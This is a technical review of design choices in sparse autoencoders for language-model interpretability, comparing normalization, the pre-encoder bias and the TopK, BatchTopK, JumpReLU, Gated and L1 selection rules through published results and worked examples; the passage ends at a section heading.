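A large $d$ can go with a trivial difference, so some of these effects may not matter in practice. This is a fair concern about the initial weights, which move FVE by about half a percentage point, and perhaps about the warmup. It is less of a concern for the pre-encoder bias, whose estimated effect of 0.043 is about as large as the gain from doubling $k$ in the GPT-4 SAEs. The details also affect metrics other than FVE. The initial decoder scale, for example, has a $d$ of 30 on loss recovered.

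A more serious limitation, which Baker and Li acknowledge, is that all the runs use one small language model, one layer, one dictionary width and one sparsity level. The combination is also unusual. Gao and colleagues warn that when $k$ approaches the number of input dimensions, an SAE can do well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on a large share of tokens, much as principal component analysis would. In their SAEs for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, these dense solutions began to appear around $k = 256$, and they describe the SAE with 2,048 latents and $k = 256$ as perhaps an intermediate case. Baker and Li use the same two settings on GELU-1L, which has only 512 dimensions, so the number of active latents is half the number of dimensions. An SAE with 32 active latents out of 100,000 might respond quite differently, especially to the ReLU, which should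 hardly matter when nearly every selected value is positive.

Training time could also matter. Gao and colleagues found that removing the encoder bias from a TopK SAE slowed training slightly but didn't change the error at convergence. Several of the six details act mainly on the first steps of training, so some of their effect on FVE might also fade in a longer run. The pre-encoder bias would be the most interesting detail to test this way, because it doesn't change which functions an SAE can compute.

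## Normalization and an input bias in models of formal languages

An earlier experiment, which changed the pre-encoder bias together with normalization (rescaling a vector to a fixed length), produced much larger effects than any in GELU-1L. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on small transformers that had learned artificial languages. The rules of these languages are explicit, so researchers can list in advance what a model should keep track of. In one language, normalizing the SAE's output as well as its input cut the share of the transformer's strings that were valid from 99.76% to 0.0%.

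### Three grammars and four designs

A probabilistic context-free grammar generates each language. It starts from one symbol and keeps replacing symbols, choosing at random among fixed rules, until only tokens remain.

Dyck-2 consists of correctly matched round and square brackets, such as ([])(). A model that generates it has to track which brackets are still open. Expr consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its one, two or three operands, and the basic operands are single digits. A single count of the expressions still needed is enough to determine when a string is complete. The count starts at 1, drops by 1 at each digit, stays the same at a one-operand operator, and rises by 1 or 2 at operators that take two or three operands. The string ends when the count reaches 0, so for "binary 3 unary 5" the count after each symbol is 2, 1, 1, 0. English is a toy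 fragment of the language with subjects, verbs and objects, built from six parts of speech with ten words each.

For each language, Menon and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and 128-dimensional activations. More than 99% of the strings these models generated were valid. The SAEs took the output of the first layer as input, had between 128 and 1,024 latents, and used either TopK or an L1 penalty to enforce sparsity. To score an SAE, the researchers replaced the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, generated strings with the transformer, and counted the valid ones. The table gives the percentage of valid strings for four designs.

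| Language and sparsity rule | No normalization | Input and decoder normalized, with pre-encoder bias | Input normalized | Input and reconstruction normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2, TopK | 49.27 | 3.48 | 50.02 | 0.06 |
| Expr, TopK | 99.88 | 69.14 | 99.76 | 0.0 |
| English, TopK | 92.46 | 50.12 | 80.79 | 0.37 |
| Dyck-2, L1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Expr, L1 | 33.31 | 6.50 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
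| English, L1 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

This score and FVE cannot be converted into each other. A single illegal token makes a whole string invalid, so even a low error rate per token can invalidate many strings. If strings were 50 tokens long and errors were independent, a validity of 69% would mean an illegal step at only about 0.7% of tokens. The score can also be too high. A lone digit is a valid Expr string, so a damaged transformer that always wrote "7" and stopped would score 100%.

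The appendix plots reconstruction losses during training but doesn't give their numerical values, so the swings can't be restated in FVE points or as changes in unexplained variance. It does report that the loss falls as a power law in the SAE's width for all four TopK designs, including the one with normalized reconstructions, which hardly ever produces a valid string. If that design's loss compares normalized vectors with each other, the missing length doesn't affect it, and training would look normal throughout.

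Two of the comparisons change only one thing. Normalizing the input barely changes the variance TopK explains on Expr and Dyck-2, but lowers it by about 12 percentage points on English. Normalizing the reconstruction as well destroys the output in all three languages.

The result for the design with the pre-encoder bias is harder to interpret, because that design differs from the unnormalized one in three ways. It differs from the design that normalizes only the input in two ways, the bias and the normalized decoder, and it scores 31 points lower than that design on Expr and English and 47 points lower on Dyck-2. We can't tell from the table how much of that loss comes from each change. Baker and Li avoided this problem by varying only the bias.

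Each entry is also an average over all the widths and sparsity settings. An average of 33.31% for L1 on Expr could mean that every SAE preserved a third of the strings, or that a third of the SAEs worked and the rest failed completely. The second is probably closer to the truth, because the researchers looked for interpretable latents only in SAEs with high accuracy, and they list one from an unnormalized L1 SAE on Expr. So at least one L1 SAE worked well, and some of the near-zero averages may reflect penalties that were too strong. The table also doesn't show how much the results varied across seeds.

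### What normalization does to a vector's length

The activations (3, 4) and (30, 40) point in the same direction but have lengths 5 and 50. Scaling either to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), so an SAE that normalizes its input processes both identically. If it also normalizes its reconstruction, the closest it can get to either activation is (0.6, 0.8). That reconstruction has exactly the right direction, but its squared error is 64% of the squared length for the shorter activation and 96% for the longer one.

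Changing an activation's length can affect later layers, even though attention and the MLP (the two parts of a layer) each normalize their input in most modern transformers, including the code that Menon and colleagues built on. Each part adds its output to the unnormalized vector, so that vector's length affects the direction of the sum. Suppose attention responds to (3, 4) by adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The sum is 45 degrees from the original. If we replace (3, 4) with (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1, attention adds the same vector, but the sum is now 79 degrees from the original. The MLP's input is then mostly attention's output, and the information already in the activation makes up only a small part of it.

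A normalized input is less harmful because the decoder can still produce long vectors. If a vector's direction largely predicts its length, as it might in a language with a few dozen tokens, the SAE can learn to restore the length. That may be why Expr loses so little.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) does measure FVE, using the language model Qwen3-8B. Its SAEs score each latent by the angle between the latent's encoder row and the input, ignoring the input's length. The figures below come from short training runs on layer 27, where activations have a typical length of about 407.

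| Treatment of length | FVE | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from the input and never restored | 0.01–0.14 | 88–97% |
| One learned multiplier shared by all tokens | 0.45 | 76% |
| Each reconstruction rescaled to its input's length | 0.55 | 0% |

Leaving the length out lowers FVE by 0.41 or more and roughly doubles the unexplained variance. Naihin and Stambler don't report the spread across seeds for these runs, but the gap is hundreds of times the spread in GELU-1L. According to them, the latents die because most of the error comes from the wrong overall scale, which leaves hardly any gradient for improving directions.

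A single multiplier recovers most of the loss, which suggests that getting the overall scale right matters more than getting each token's length right. This is only a rough comparison, because the designs differ in a few other constraints, but it is consistent with another of their tests, in which exchanging the directions of two tokens' activations disturbed Qwen's predictions 219 times as much as exchanging their lengths. It's quite possible that multiplying every normalized reconstruction by one well-chosen constant would have recovered much of the accuracy in the formal languages.

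Normalizing the reconstruction is harmless if the SAE then multiplies it by the input's length. In longer runs on layer 18, Naihin and Stambler got an FVE of 0.767 this way, against 0.770 for a standard SAE. That is about 1% more unexplained variance, which is too small a difference to interpret without knowing how much the results vary between seeds.

Naihin and Stambler also tried an SAE close to the formal-language design with the pre-encoder bias. It normalized the input, fixed the decoder directions at length 1, subtracted a pre-encoder bias, and did not restore the input's length. Its FVE was 0.297, with 93.5% of latents dead. On the same layer, with the same amount of training, an SAE that also normalized its encoder rows and scaled its latents by a learned power of the input's length reached 0.772. The first SAE therefore left about three times as much variance unexplained. They attribute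 the difference to the encoder rows. In their account, latents whose rows happen to grow long are selected as active over the others, which then stop learning.

Their standard SAE also has the pre-encoder bias and the fixed-length decoder, and it works well, so neither is harmful by itself in that setting. The problem comes from combining them with a normalized input. I suspect something similar causes the poor scores on formal languages, but I can't confirm it from the table.

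Length can also affect the dictionary while barely changing the scores. Fengyuan Hu (2024), in *normalizing sparse autoencoders*, kept every latent activation in an SAE for GPT-2 below 1, so the decoder vectors had to account for the length. Loss recovered was indistinguishable from the baseline's, and reconstruction error was slightly higher. But some decoder vectors were almost parallel, and Hu suspects that the SAE had learned the same direction at several lengths. If so, counting latents would overestimate the number of features.

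The extreme activations of large language models are a separate problem. How much normalization helps with them depends on a few unusual tokens and directions.

### The parallel with disentanglement

Menon and colleagues connect the sensitivity in their table to an older result about images. Researchers had hoped that autoencoders trained without labels would learn disentangled representations, in which each variable tracks one factor, such as an object's size or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible unless the method has inductive biases, which are built-in assumptions that favour some solutions over others, and the data suit those assumptions.

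The idea is easiest to see with two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Define

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These new variables are also independent standard Gaussians, and each one mixes both factors. A decoder that turns $z_1$ and $z_2$ into images can be rewritten to produce the same images from $u$ and $v$, so someone who sees only the images can't tell which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. For any such set, infinitely many invertible transformations mix every factor into every new variable and leave the distribution unchanged.

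The theorem doesn't carry over directly to SAEs. It allows arbitrary generative models, while an SAE's decoder is linear, and it doesn't involve sparsity. If only one factor is active, with values (5, 0), the rotation above turns it into about (3.5, 3.5), which needs two active latents instead of one. A preference for sparsity can therefore rule out the rotated solution. But that preference is itself an inductive bias, and it leads to the right directions only if the network's features are sparse and linear. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that each SAE's internal assumptions limit which concepts it can detect.

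The table also supports the parallel less than it may seem to, because the theorem concerns solutions that fit the data equally well but have different factors, while the designs in the table differ greatly in how well they fit. A design that discards length fails simply because it lacks that information.

The experiments by Locatello and colleagues are closer to the problem with FVE. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, using 50 seeds per setting. On average, the choice of training objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. Menon and colleagues cite the 37% as a sign of how much the objective matters, whereas Locatello and colleagues took it to mean that seeds and hyperparameters mattered more. Locatello and colleagues also tested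 whether reconstruction error, or other scores that need no labels, could be used to identify the well-disentangled models, and found some correlations but no consistent pattern.

### Latents that match a concept without controlling it

Some of the formal-language SAEs learned latents that look like variables in the grammars. In Expr, one latent was active when exactly one more expression was needed, with a correlation of 0.972 between its activation and that description. In English, the correlations were 0.985 for a latent that tracked adjectives and 0.999 for one that tracked adverbs. In Dyck-2, a latent that tracked a depth of at least 11 open brackets had a correlation of 0.924. All four latents came from TopK SAEs with no normalization and no pre-encoder bias.

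Menon and colleagues then tested whether the transformer's output depended on these latents by clamping them, or holding a latent at a chosen value on every token while the model generated text. If the Expr latent controlled the counter, a high value should make the model finish after one more expression, however many the string needed. They gave the model four unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and clamped the latent at its largest observed value, zero, and the negative of that largest value. The model generated the correct number of expressions every time.

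In English they clamped the adjective latent at 11 values across the same range. Only nouns can follow adjectives in this grammar, so a latent that signalled "adjective" to the next layer should have produced more nouns. The mix of parts of speech and the share of grammatical sentences hardly changed. Latents for verbs, adverbs and conjunctions gave the same result.

This is a serious problem for the view that a latent with a clear meaning must be a feature the network uses, but it doesn't prove that the network has no adjective direction. When the adjective latent is clamped to zero, other latents may still identify the particular word, and the next layer can use the word to predict that a noun must follow. The English latents came from an SAE with 1,024 latents and $k = 128$, which allows as many active latents as the activation has dimensions and so leaves plenty of room for redundancy.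 The Expr latent is harder to explain this way, since its SAE had only 256 latents and $k = 16$.

Menon and colleagues produced latents that affected the transformer's output by adding a term to the training loss. The term takes two tokens from the same string with similar latents, blends the latents, and penalizes the SAE if the transformer's output differs from the matching blend of the two original outputs. With this term, raising an adjective latent made nouns more common, but large increases made sentences much less grammatical.

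The new loss is also biased, towards latents whose effect on the output is close to linear. The researchers think this favours latents that act through the MLP over those that act through attention. In English, they found interpretable latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible next words don't depend on the rest of the sentence. They found none in Dyck-2 and Expr, where the model has to use attention to track brackets or count expressions.

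## The rule that selects the active latents

In Menon and colleagues' formal-language experiments, SAEs with TopK usually preserved much more of the transformer's accuracy than SAEs with an L1 penalty. The selection rule can also have a large effect on FVE. In GELU-1L, letting the number of active latents vary between tokens in a batch, instead of giving every token the same number, halves the unexplained variance. Adding random noise just before the selection multiplies the unexplained variance by almost seven.

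### How an L1 penalty shrinks activations

In the older SAEs that combine a ReLU with an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the amount of shrinkage can be calculated for a single latent. Take a feature whose direction has length 1 and whose strength is $c$ whenever it is active, and suppose that one latent has learned exactly this direction. If the latent has the value $f$, the feature adds

$$(c - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

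to the loss. The derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2(c - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = c - \lambda/2$. With $c = 4$ and $\lambda = 2$, the best value is therefore 3. The correct value of 4 would give a loss of 8, whereas 3 gives a loss of 1 + 6 = 7.

The reconstruction is then too small by 1, so the squared error is 1/16 of the feature's squared strength. If the feature is rare enough for its mean to be close to zero, the latent explains about 94% of the feature's variance instead of all of it. A feature of strength 2 also loses 1, which leaves a quarter of its variance unexplained, and a feature of strength 1 or less gets no active latent. Shrinking the latents for the strong features doesn't reduce $L_0$, because a latent with the value 3 counts towards $L_0$ just as much as a latent with the value 4.

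A ReLU also makes it hard to turn a latent off when its feature is absent without weakening it when the feature is present. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a latent whose encoder output is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. Suppose the output is 4 when the feature is present and varies between −1 and 1 when it is absent. The ReLU lets values of up to 1 through as false positives. Lowering the encoder bias by 1 removes them but also reduces the 4 to 3.

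Shrinkage accounts for only part of the error that the L1 penalty adds. Gao and colleagues froze an SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, then searched for the activation values that minimized the error. The best values were higher on average than the encoder's own for ReLU SAEs, as the calculation above predicts, but not for TopK SAEs. Even with the best values, ReLU SAEs reconstructed worse than TopK SAEs, so the L1 penalty probably also leads to worse directions or worse choices of latents.

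### Separating selection from size

The Gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent, one to decide whether the latent is active and one to set its value. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Its encoder is

$$f = \mathbf{1}\big[\pi_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big), \qquad \pi_{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

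The bracket is 1 for each latent whose gate value is positive and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate values, so it no longer lowers the values that the decoder uses. The step from 0 to 1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the gate would lack a useful training signal. The loss therefore has a third term, which is the error in reconstructing the activation from the positive gate values alone, using a frozen copy of the decoder.

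To save parameters, each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is a rescaled copy of the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$. If the scaling factor is $\rho$, the gate opens exactly when the second path's value before the ReLU exceeds $b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\, b_{\text{gate}}$. The two paths then amount to a single path with a threshold, which is the JumpReLU function:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

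In the earlier example, a threshold of 1 removes the false positives and leaves the 4 unchanged.

JumpReLU SAEs learn this threshold directly, and their loss includes a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its value. For the single feature, keeping the latent at the full value $c$ adds $\lambda$ to the loss, while turning it off adds $c^2$. The latent therefore stays on when $c$ is greater than $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and its value doesn't shrink. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows more generally that a ReLU solves a sparse approximation problem with an L1 penalty, while JumpReLU and TopK solve one based on the number of active latents.

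The threshold is awkward to train. On any one token, moving it slightly usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over many tokens, though, a slightly higher threshold turns off the latent wherever its value was only just above the old one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show in *Jumping Ahead* that the slope of the average loss is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

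where $z_i$ is the latent's value before the threshold, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often $z_i$ falls near the threshold. The expectation is the extra squared error from turning off a latent at the threshold, and $\lambda$ is the penalty saved. Training raises the threshold while the saving is larger and lowers it while the error is larger. In practice the code estimates this slope from the few tokens whose values lie in a very narrow window around the threshold.

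TopK avoids this difficulty, because it has neither a penalty nor a learned threshold.

### The early comparisons

The paper that introduced each rule reported better reconstruction than earlier rules achieved. The Gated study compared Gated SAEs with L1-trained SAEs on GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. It gave the L1-trained SAEs dictionaries 50% wider because Gated SAEs use more compute per training step. At a given $L_0$, the Gated SAEs recovered more of the language model's loss, and at many sites they needed half as many active latents to recover the same amount.

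To measure shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

which is 1 for unbiased reconstructions and below 1 for reconstructions that are too short. In the single-feature example it is 9/12, or 0.75, and dividing the value 3 by 0.75 restores the correct 4. The Gated SAEs had ratios close to 1, while the L1-trained SAEs fell below 1, and further below as the penalty increased. Another experiment froze an L1-trained SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. That removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement, which agrees with the result of Gao and colleagues.

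The remaining improvement could come from a better dictionary or from an encoder that uses its dictionary better. An appendix separates the two by replacing the encoders with a slower search algorithm that chooses the latents and their values. With this algorithm, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best L1-trained one. That L1-trained dictionary came from an SAE with about 100 active latents, while the best Gated dictionaries came from SAEs with 20 to 30, so the L1 penalty may harm the dictionary more at high sparsity. Still, much of the gain in reconstruction seems to have come from the encoder, and a better encoder is not evidence that the decoder directions are closer to the network's features.

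Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on GPT-4 activations and found that, at the same $L_0$, TopK had a lower error than ReLU and about the same error as Gated. TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary width. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU reconstructed better than Gated and at least as well as TopK, an improvement they called mild. Five people rated 405 latents without knowing which SAE each came from, and found the three kinds similarly interpretable.

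These studies don't provide a reliable ranking. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the Gated and TopK comparisons differ in how they matched dictionary widths, measured reconstruction and handled dead latents. The Gated study scored SAEs by loss recovered, and *Jumping Ahead* mainly by the increase in the language model's loss, so neither headline result can be converted into FVE points.

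### One budget for a whole batch

TopK has an obvious weakness, which Gao and colleagues list among their own method's limitations. It uses exactly $k$ latents on every token, although some tokens presumably need more than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed applying the limit to the whole batch. For a batch of $B$ tokens, where latent $j$ has the value $a_j^{(b)}$ on token $b$, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the selected set as

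$$\mathcal{I} = \underset{|\mathcal{S}| = Bk}{\arg\max} \sum_{(b,j) \in \mathcal{S}} a_j^{(b)}$$

That is, BatchTopK ranks all the values in the batch together and keeps the largest $Bk$ of them.

Suppose a batch has two tokens, all the decoder directions are perpendicular, and $k = 2$. The latents' values are 5, 4, 3 and 1 on the first token and 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 2 and 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 on the first and only 2 on the second. Both keep four values, but TopK leaves out 18% of the total squared length and BatchTopK leaves out 2.4%.

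The gain comes from moving one place for an active latent from one token to another. TopK uses that place for a value of 0.5, which reduces the squared error by 0.25, whereas a value of 3 would have reduced it by 9. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the same idea as constrained optimization. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token, in effect a separate penalty on each active latent, while BatchTopK has one multiplier for the whole batch. JumpReLU's $\lambda$ is also a shared penalty. In this idealized case, with perpendicular directions of length 1 and accurate values, BatchTopK and JumpReLU would select the same latents if they had the same $L_0$.

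BatchTopK suits the ratio-of-sums version of FVE especially well, since that score also adds up squared errors over all tokens before dividing. In the example, the unexplained share for the token with small values rises from 1.2% to 7%, and an average of per-token ratios would give that increase full weight. That average still improves, from about 10% to 4.5%, but by a much smaller factor than the ratio of sums.

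Selecting latents across a batch is inconvenient after training, because a token's active latents would depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore average the smallest selected value from each of many batches and use the result as a single JumpReLU threshold for all latents.

In tests with $k$ set to 16, 32 and 64, BatchTopK had a lower error than TopK in every test on Gemma 2 2B and in most tests on GPT-2 small. The number of latents BatchTopK activated per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with very few were mostly the special marker at the start of a text. Nothing comes before this marker, so its activation is always the same and one latent can reproduce it, but TopK would still use all $k$.

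Other designs try to predict how many latents a token needs. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates the complexity of the context with a linear probe and sets $k$ accordingly. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) calls the best choice of $k$ an open problem and replaces $k$ with sparsemax, a function that determines the number of active latents from the input.

### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU on the same model

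Baker and Li trained sparse autoencoders with each of the three rules on GELU-1L, using 2,048 latents, as baselines for their noise experiments. The scores without noise were as follows.

| Rule | Average active latents | FVE | Unexplained variance relative to TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 256 | 0.900 | |
| JumpReLU | 270 | 0.921 | −21% |
| BatchTopK | 256 | 0.951 | −51% |

Applying the limit on active latents to the whole batch instead of to each token raises FVE by 0.051, about 50 times the usual seed spread of 0.001. This halves the unexplained variance without changing the average number of active latents or the number of parameters.

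The gain is still close to the pre-encoder bias's estimated effect of 0.043. If the two effects added up, a comparison that changed both the bias and the selection rule could show a gain of almost 0.1 or almost nothing. These SAEs also have unusually many active latents for the size of GELU-1L's activations, so the gain may differ elsewhere. Baker and Li don't report how the number of active latents varied between tokens, so the variable-sparsity explanation rests on the arithmetic above and the GPT-2 results.

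BatchTopK's lead over JumpReLU, 0.951 to 0.921, is more puzzling. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats the two as the best current designs, and after training, it converts each BatchTopK SAE to a JumpReLU SAE with one global threshold. A JumpReLU SAE can therefore compute nearly the same function as a BatchTopK SAE, so its lower score is probably due to how it was trained.

One possible explanation is that Baker and Li trained for only 10,000 steps of 1,024 tokens, or about 10 million tokens, compared with 8 billion in *Jumping Ahead*. JumpReLU's thresholds receive gradients only from tokens whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold, so they may need more data than the other weights. Another possible explanation is that the JumpReLU SAEs had a different auxiliary loss.

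Other comparisons of BatchTopK and JumpReLU give mixed results. On GPT-2 small, Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error, but JumpReLU harmed the language model's predictions less at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$. On artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* found the two very close in reconstruction at the same $L_0$. The evidence for replacing TopK with a shared budget is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

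### The number of active latents

A rule's effect on FVE is easy to confuse with the effect of the number of latents it keeps. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) measured the effect of that number in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*. They trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer that predicts the next event in a patient's medical record, and varied $k$ and the dictionary width. The table gives the FVE for layer 6.

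| Width | $k = 8$ | $k = 16$ | $k = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.669 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| 3,072 | 0.671 | 0.848 | 0.939 |
| 6,144 | 0.672 | 0.851 | 0.941 |

At the middle width, doubling $k$ from 8 to 16 raises FVE by 0.177 and more than halves the unexplained variance. Doubling $k$ again to 32 adds 0.091 and removes 60% of the remaining unexplained variance. Quadrupling the width adds only 0.003 to 0.009. Sainsbury and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between seeds, so the smallest width effects could be due to chance, but the effect of $k$ is far too large to be.

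Width matters more in larger models. According to the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs, going from 32,768 to 131,072 latents at $k = 32$ lowers FVU by about 0.055, slightly more than the drop from doubling $k$. The clinical model has only 384 dimensions and a vocabulary of 220 tokens for this data set, so 1,536 latents may already cover most of what it represents. GPT-4 presumably has far more features than any of these dictionaries have latents.

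The extra variance explained made little difference to one practical use of the clinical SAEs. Sainsbury and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the latents whether a patient died. Its accuracy, measured as the chance that it ranks a random patient who died as more likely to die than a random survivor, rose only from 0.916 to 0.938 as FVE rose from 0.671 to 0.939 at the middle width. Both accuracy figures are inflated because the records include events shortly before death that reveal the outcome.

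A fair comparison of selection rules requires closely matched $L_0$. In the clinical sweep, 5% more active latents would lower the unexplained variance by roughly 6%. At $k = 16$, that increase is less than one latent per token, yet it would raise FVE by about 0.009, as much as quadrupling the width. Baker and Li's JumpReLU SAE has 5% more active latents than their TopK SAE. If GELU-1L follows the same pattern, JumpReLU with exactly 256 active latents would still leave about 16% less variance unexplained than TopK, so the extra latents account for only a small part of its advantage. BatchTopK explains more variance than JumpReLU with fewer active latents.

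To match $L_0$ using a penalty, the researcher has to try several values of $\lambda$ and see what $L_0$ results. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tuned its ReLU and Gated penalties towards an $L_0$ of 64, and Gao and colleagues interpolated between SAEs with different sparsity levels.

Bussmann and colleagues criticize *Jumping Ahead* for comparing SAEs whose $L_0$ differed considerably. The criticism seems to apply mainly to the interpretability ratings, which used whichever SAEs came closest to 20, 75 and 150 active latents. The reconstruction results are curves over a range of $L_0$, so they don't depend on any two SAEs matching exactly. *Jumping Ahead* also offers a way to aim at a particular number, by replacing the usual penalty with

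$$\lambda \left(\frac{L_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

which is smallest when $L_0$ equals the target. Baker and Li used this form. An accurate match matters for more than FVE, since *Sparse but Wrong* reports that an SAE with the wrong $L_0$ learns the wrong features.

### Noise before the selection

When the variational SAE's noise is switched on, its FVE collapses. From each latent's mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the SAE computes

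$$z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian. TopK then keeps the $k$ values of $z$ that are furthest from zero. Baker and Li put the intended limit on what a latent can convey at about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + \mathrm{Var}(\mu_i)/\sigma_i^2)$ nats of information.

Their TopK SAE has an FVE of 0.900 without noise. Adding noise and a KL term with a weight of only 0.0001 lowers the FVE to 0.329, a drop hundreds of times the seed spread. At a KL weight of 0.01, the SAE explains no variance.

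Almost all of the loss in FVE comes from the noise rather than the KL term. Removing the KL term entirely raises FVE only to 0.351, which recovers 0.022 of the lost 0.571, or 3.9%. With the full KL weight of 1 and no noise, the same code reaches an FVE of 0.889. This is higher than the penalized TopK SAE's 0.846 because the two programs still differed in their implementation details.

Baker and Li attribute the loss to the effect of noise on which latents are selected. In a trained TopK SAE without noise, they measured the gap between the $k$-th largest value, which TopK keeps, and the next one, which it drops. The median gap is 0.0001, and 99% of gaps are below about 0.0006. The smallest standard deviation that the variational SAE's code allows is 0.05, which is 80 to 540 times as large as these gaps. Noise of this size makes the choice between the two latents essentially random.

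Noise does little harm when it only changes which of two nearly equal latents the SAE selects, since either one would probably improve the reconstruction by a similar amount. It does more harm when it makes the SAE select latents that should be off. Suppose an SAE has ten latents with perpendicular directions and keeps $k = 2$ of them. Two latents have means of 1 and 0.3, the other eight have means of 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Without noise, the SAE keeps the latents with means of 1 and 0.3 and reconstructs the input perfectly.

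Now suppose the noise turns 1 into 1.1 and 0.3 into 0.2, and gives one of the other eight latents a value of 0.35. At least one of the eight lands that far from zero about half the time. TopK keeps 1.1 and 0.35, so the reconstruction loses the real component of 0.3 and gains a false one of 0.35. Its squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.1225, or 20% of the squared length. If the SAE had selected its latents before adding the noise, it would have kept 1.1 and 0.2, and the error would have been less than 2%.

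The problem gets worse with more latents, because selecting the largest values also selects the largest noise. An SAE with 2,048 latents and $k = 256$ leaves 1,792 latents unselected, and on an average token the noise in about 80 of them is more than two standard deviations from zero.

Measurements on one of the trained variational SAEs fit this account. Of the 256 latents it selected on a token, only 29% were among the 256 with the highest means. Another 47% had lower but nonzero means, and 24% had a mean of exactly zero, so they were selected only because of noise.

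Baker and Li also varied the noise. They ran each token through the SAE twice, with independent noise, and measured the overlap as the number of latents selected both times divided by the number selected at least once. The overlap is 1 for identical sets and about 0.067 for two random sets of 256 latents. The table lists the noise's initial standard deviation, which could change during training.

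| Initial noise | TopK: FVE | TopK: overlap | BatchTopK: FVE | BatchTopK: overlap | JumpReLU: FVE | JumpReLU: overlap | JumpReLU: $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 1 | 0.951 | 1 | 0.921 | 1 | 270 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.769 | 0.210 | 0.785 | 0.709 | 270 |
| 0.082 | 0.720 | 0.262 | 0.737 | 0.188 | 0.771 | 0.722 | 269 |
| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 0.623 | 0.131 | 0.707 | 0.719 | 268 |
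| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 0.483 | 0.097 | 0.635 | 0.553 | 331 |
| 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.086 | 0.360 | 0.083 | 0.467 | 0.320 | 203 |
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 0.246 | 0.076 | 0.340 | 0.263 | 122 |

At a noise level of 0.223, two passes of the TopK SAE over the same token share only about 50 of their 256 latents, compared with 32 under random selection. Even the weakest noise lowers TopK's FVE by 0.151, which multiplies the unexplained variance by two and a half. BatchTopK is no more robust. Its lead over TopK falls from 0.051 without noise to 0.020 at the weakest level and disappears at the strongest, so the rule that works better for an ordinary SAE does not always work better for a noisy one.

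This instability would make a variational TopK SAE hard to use for interpretability, regardless of its FVE. A researcher trying to learn which concepts the language model represents on a token would get a largely different list on each pass.

### How a learned threshold fails

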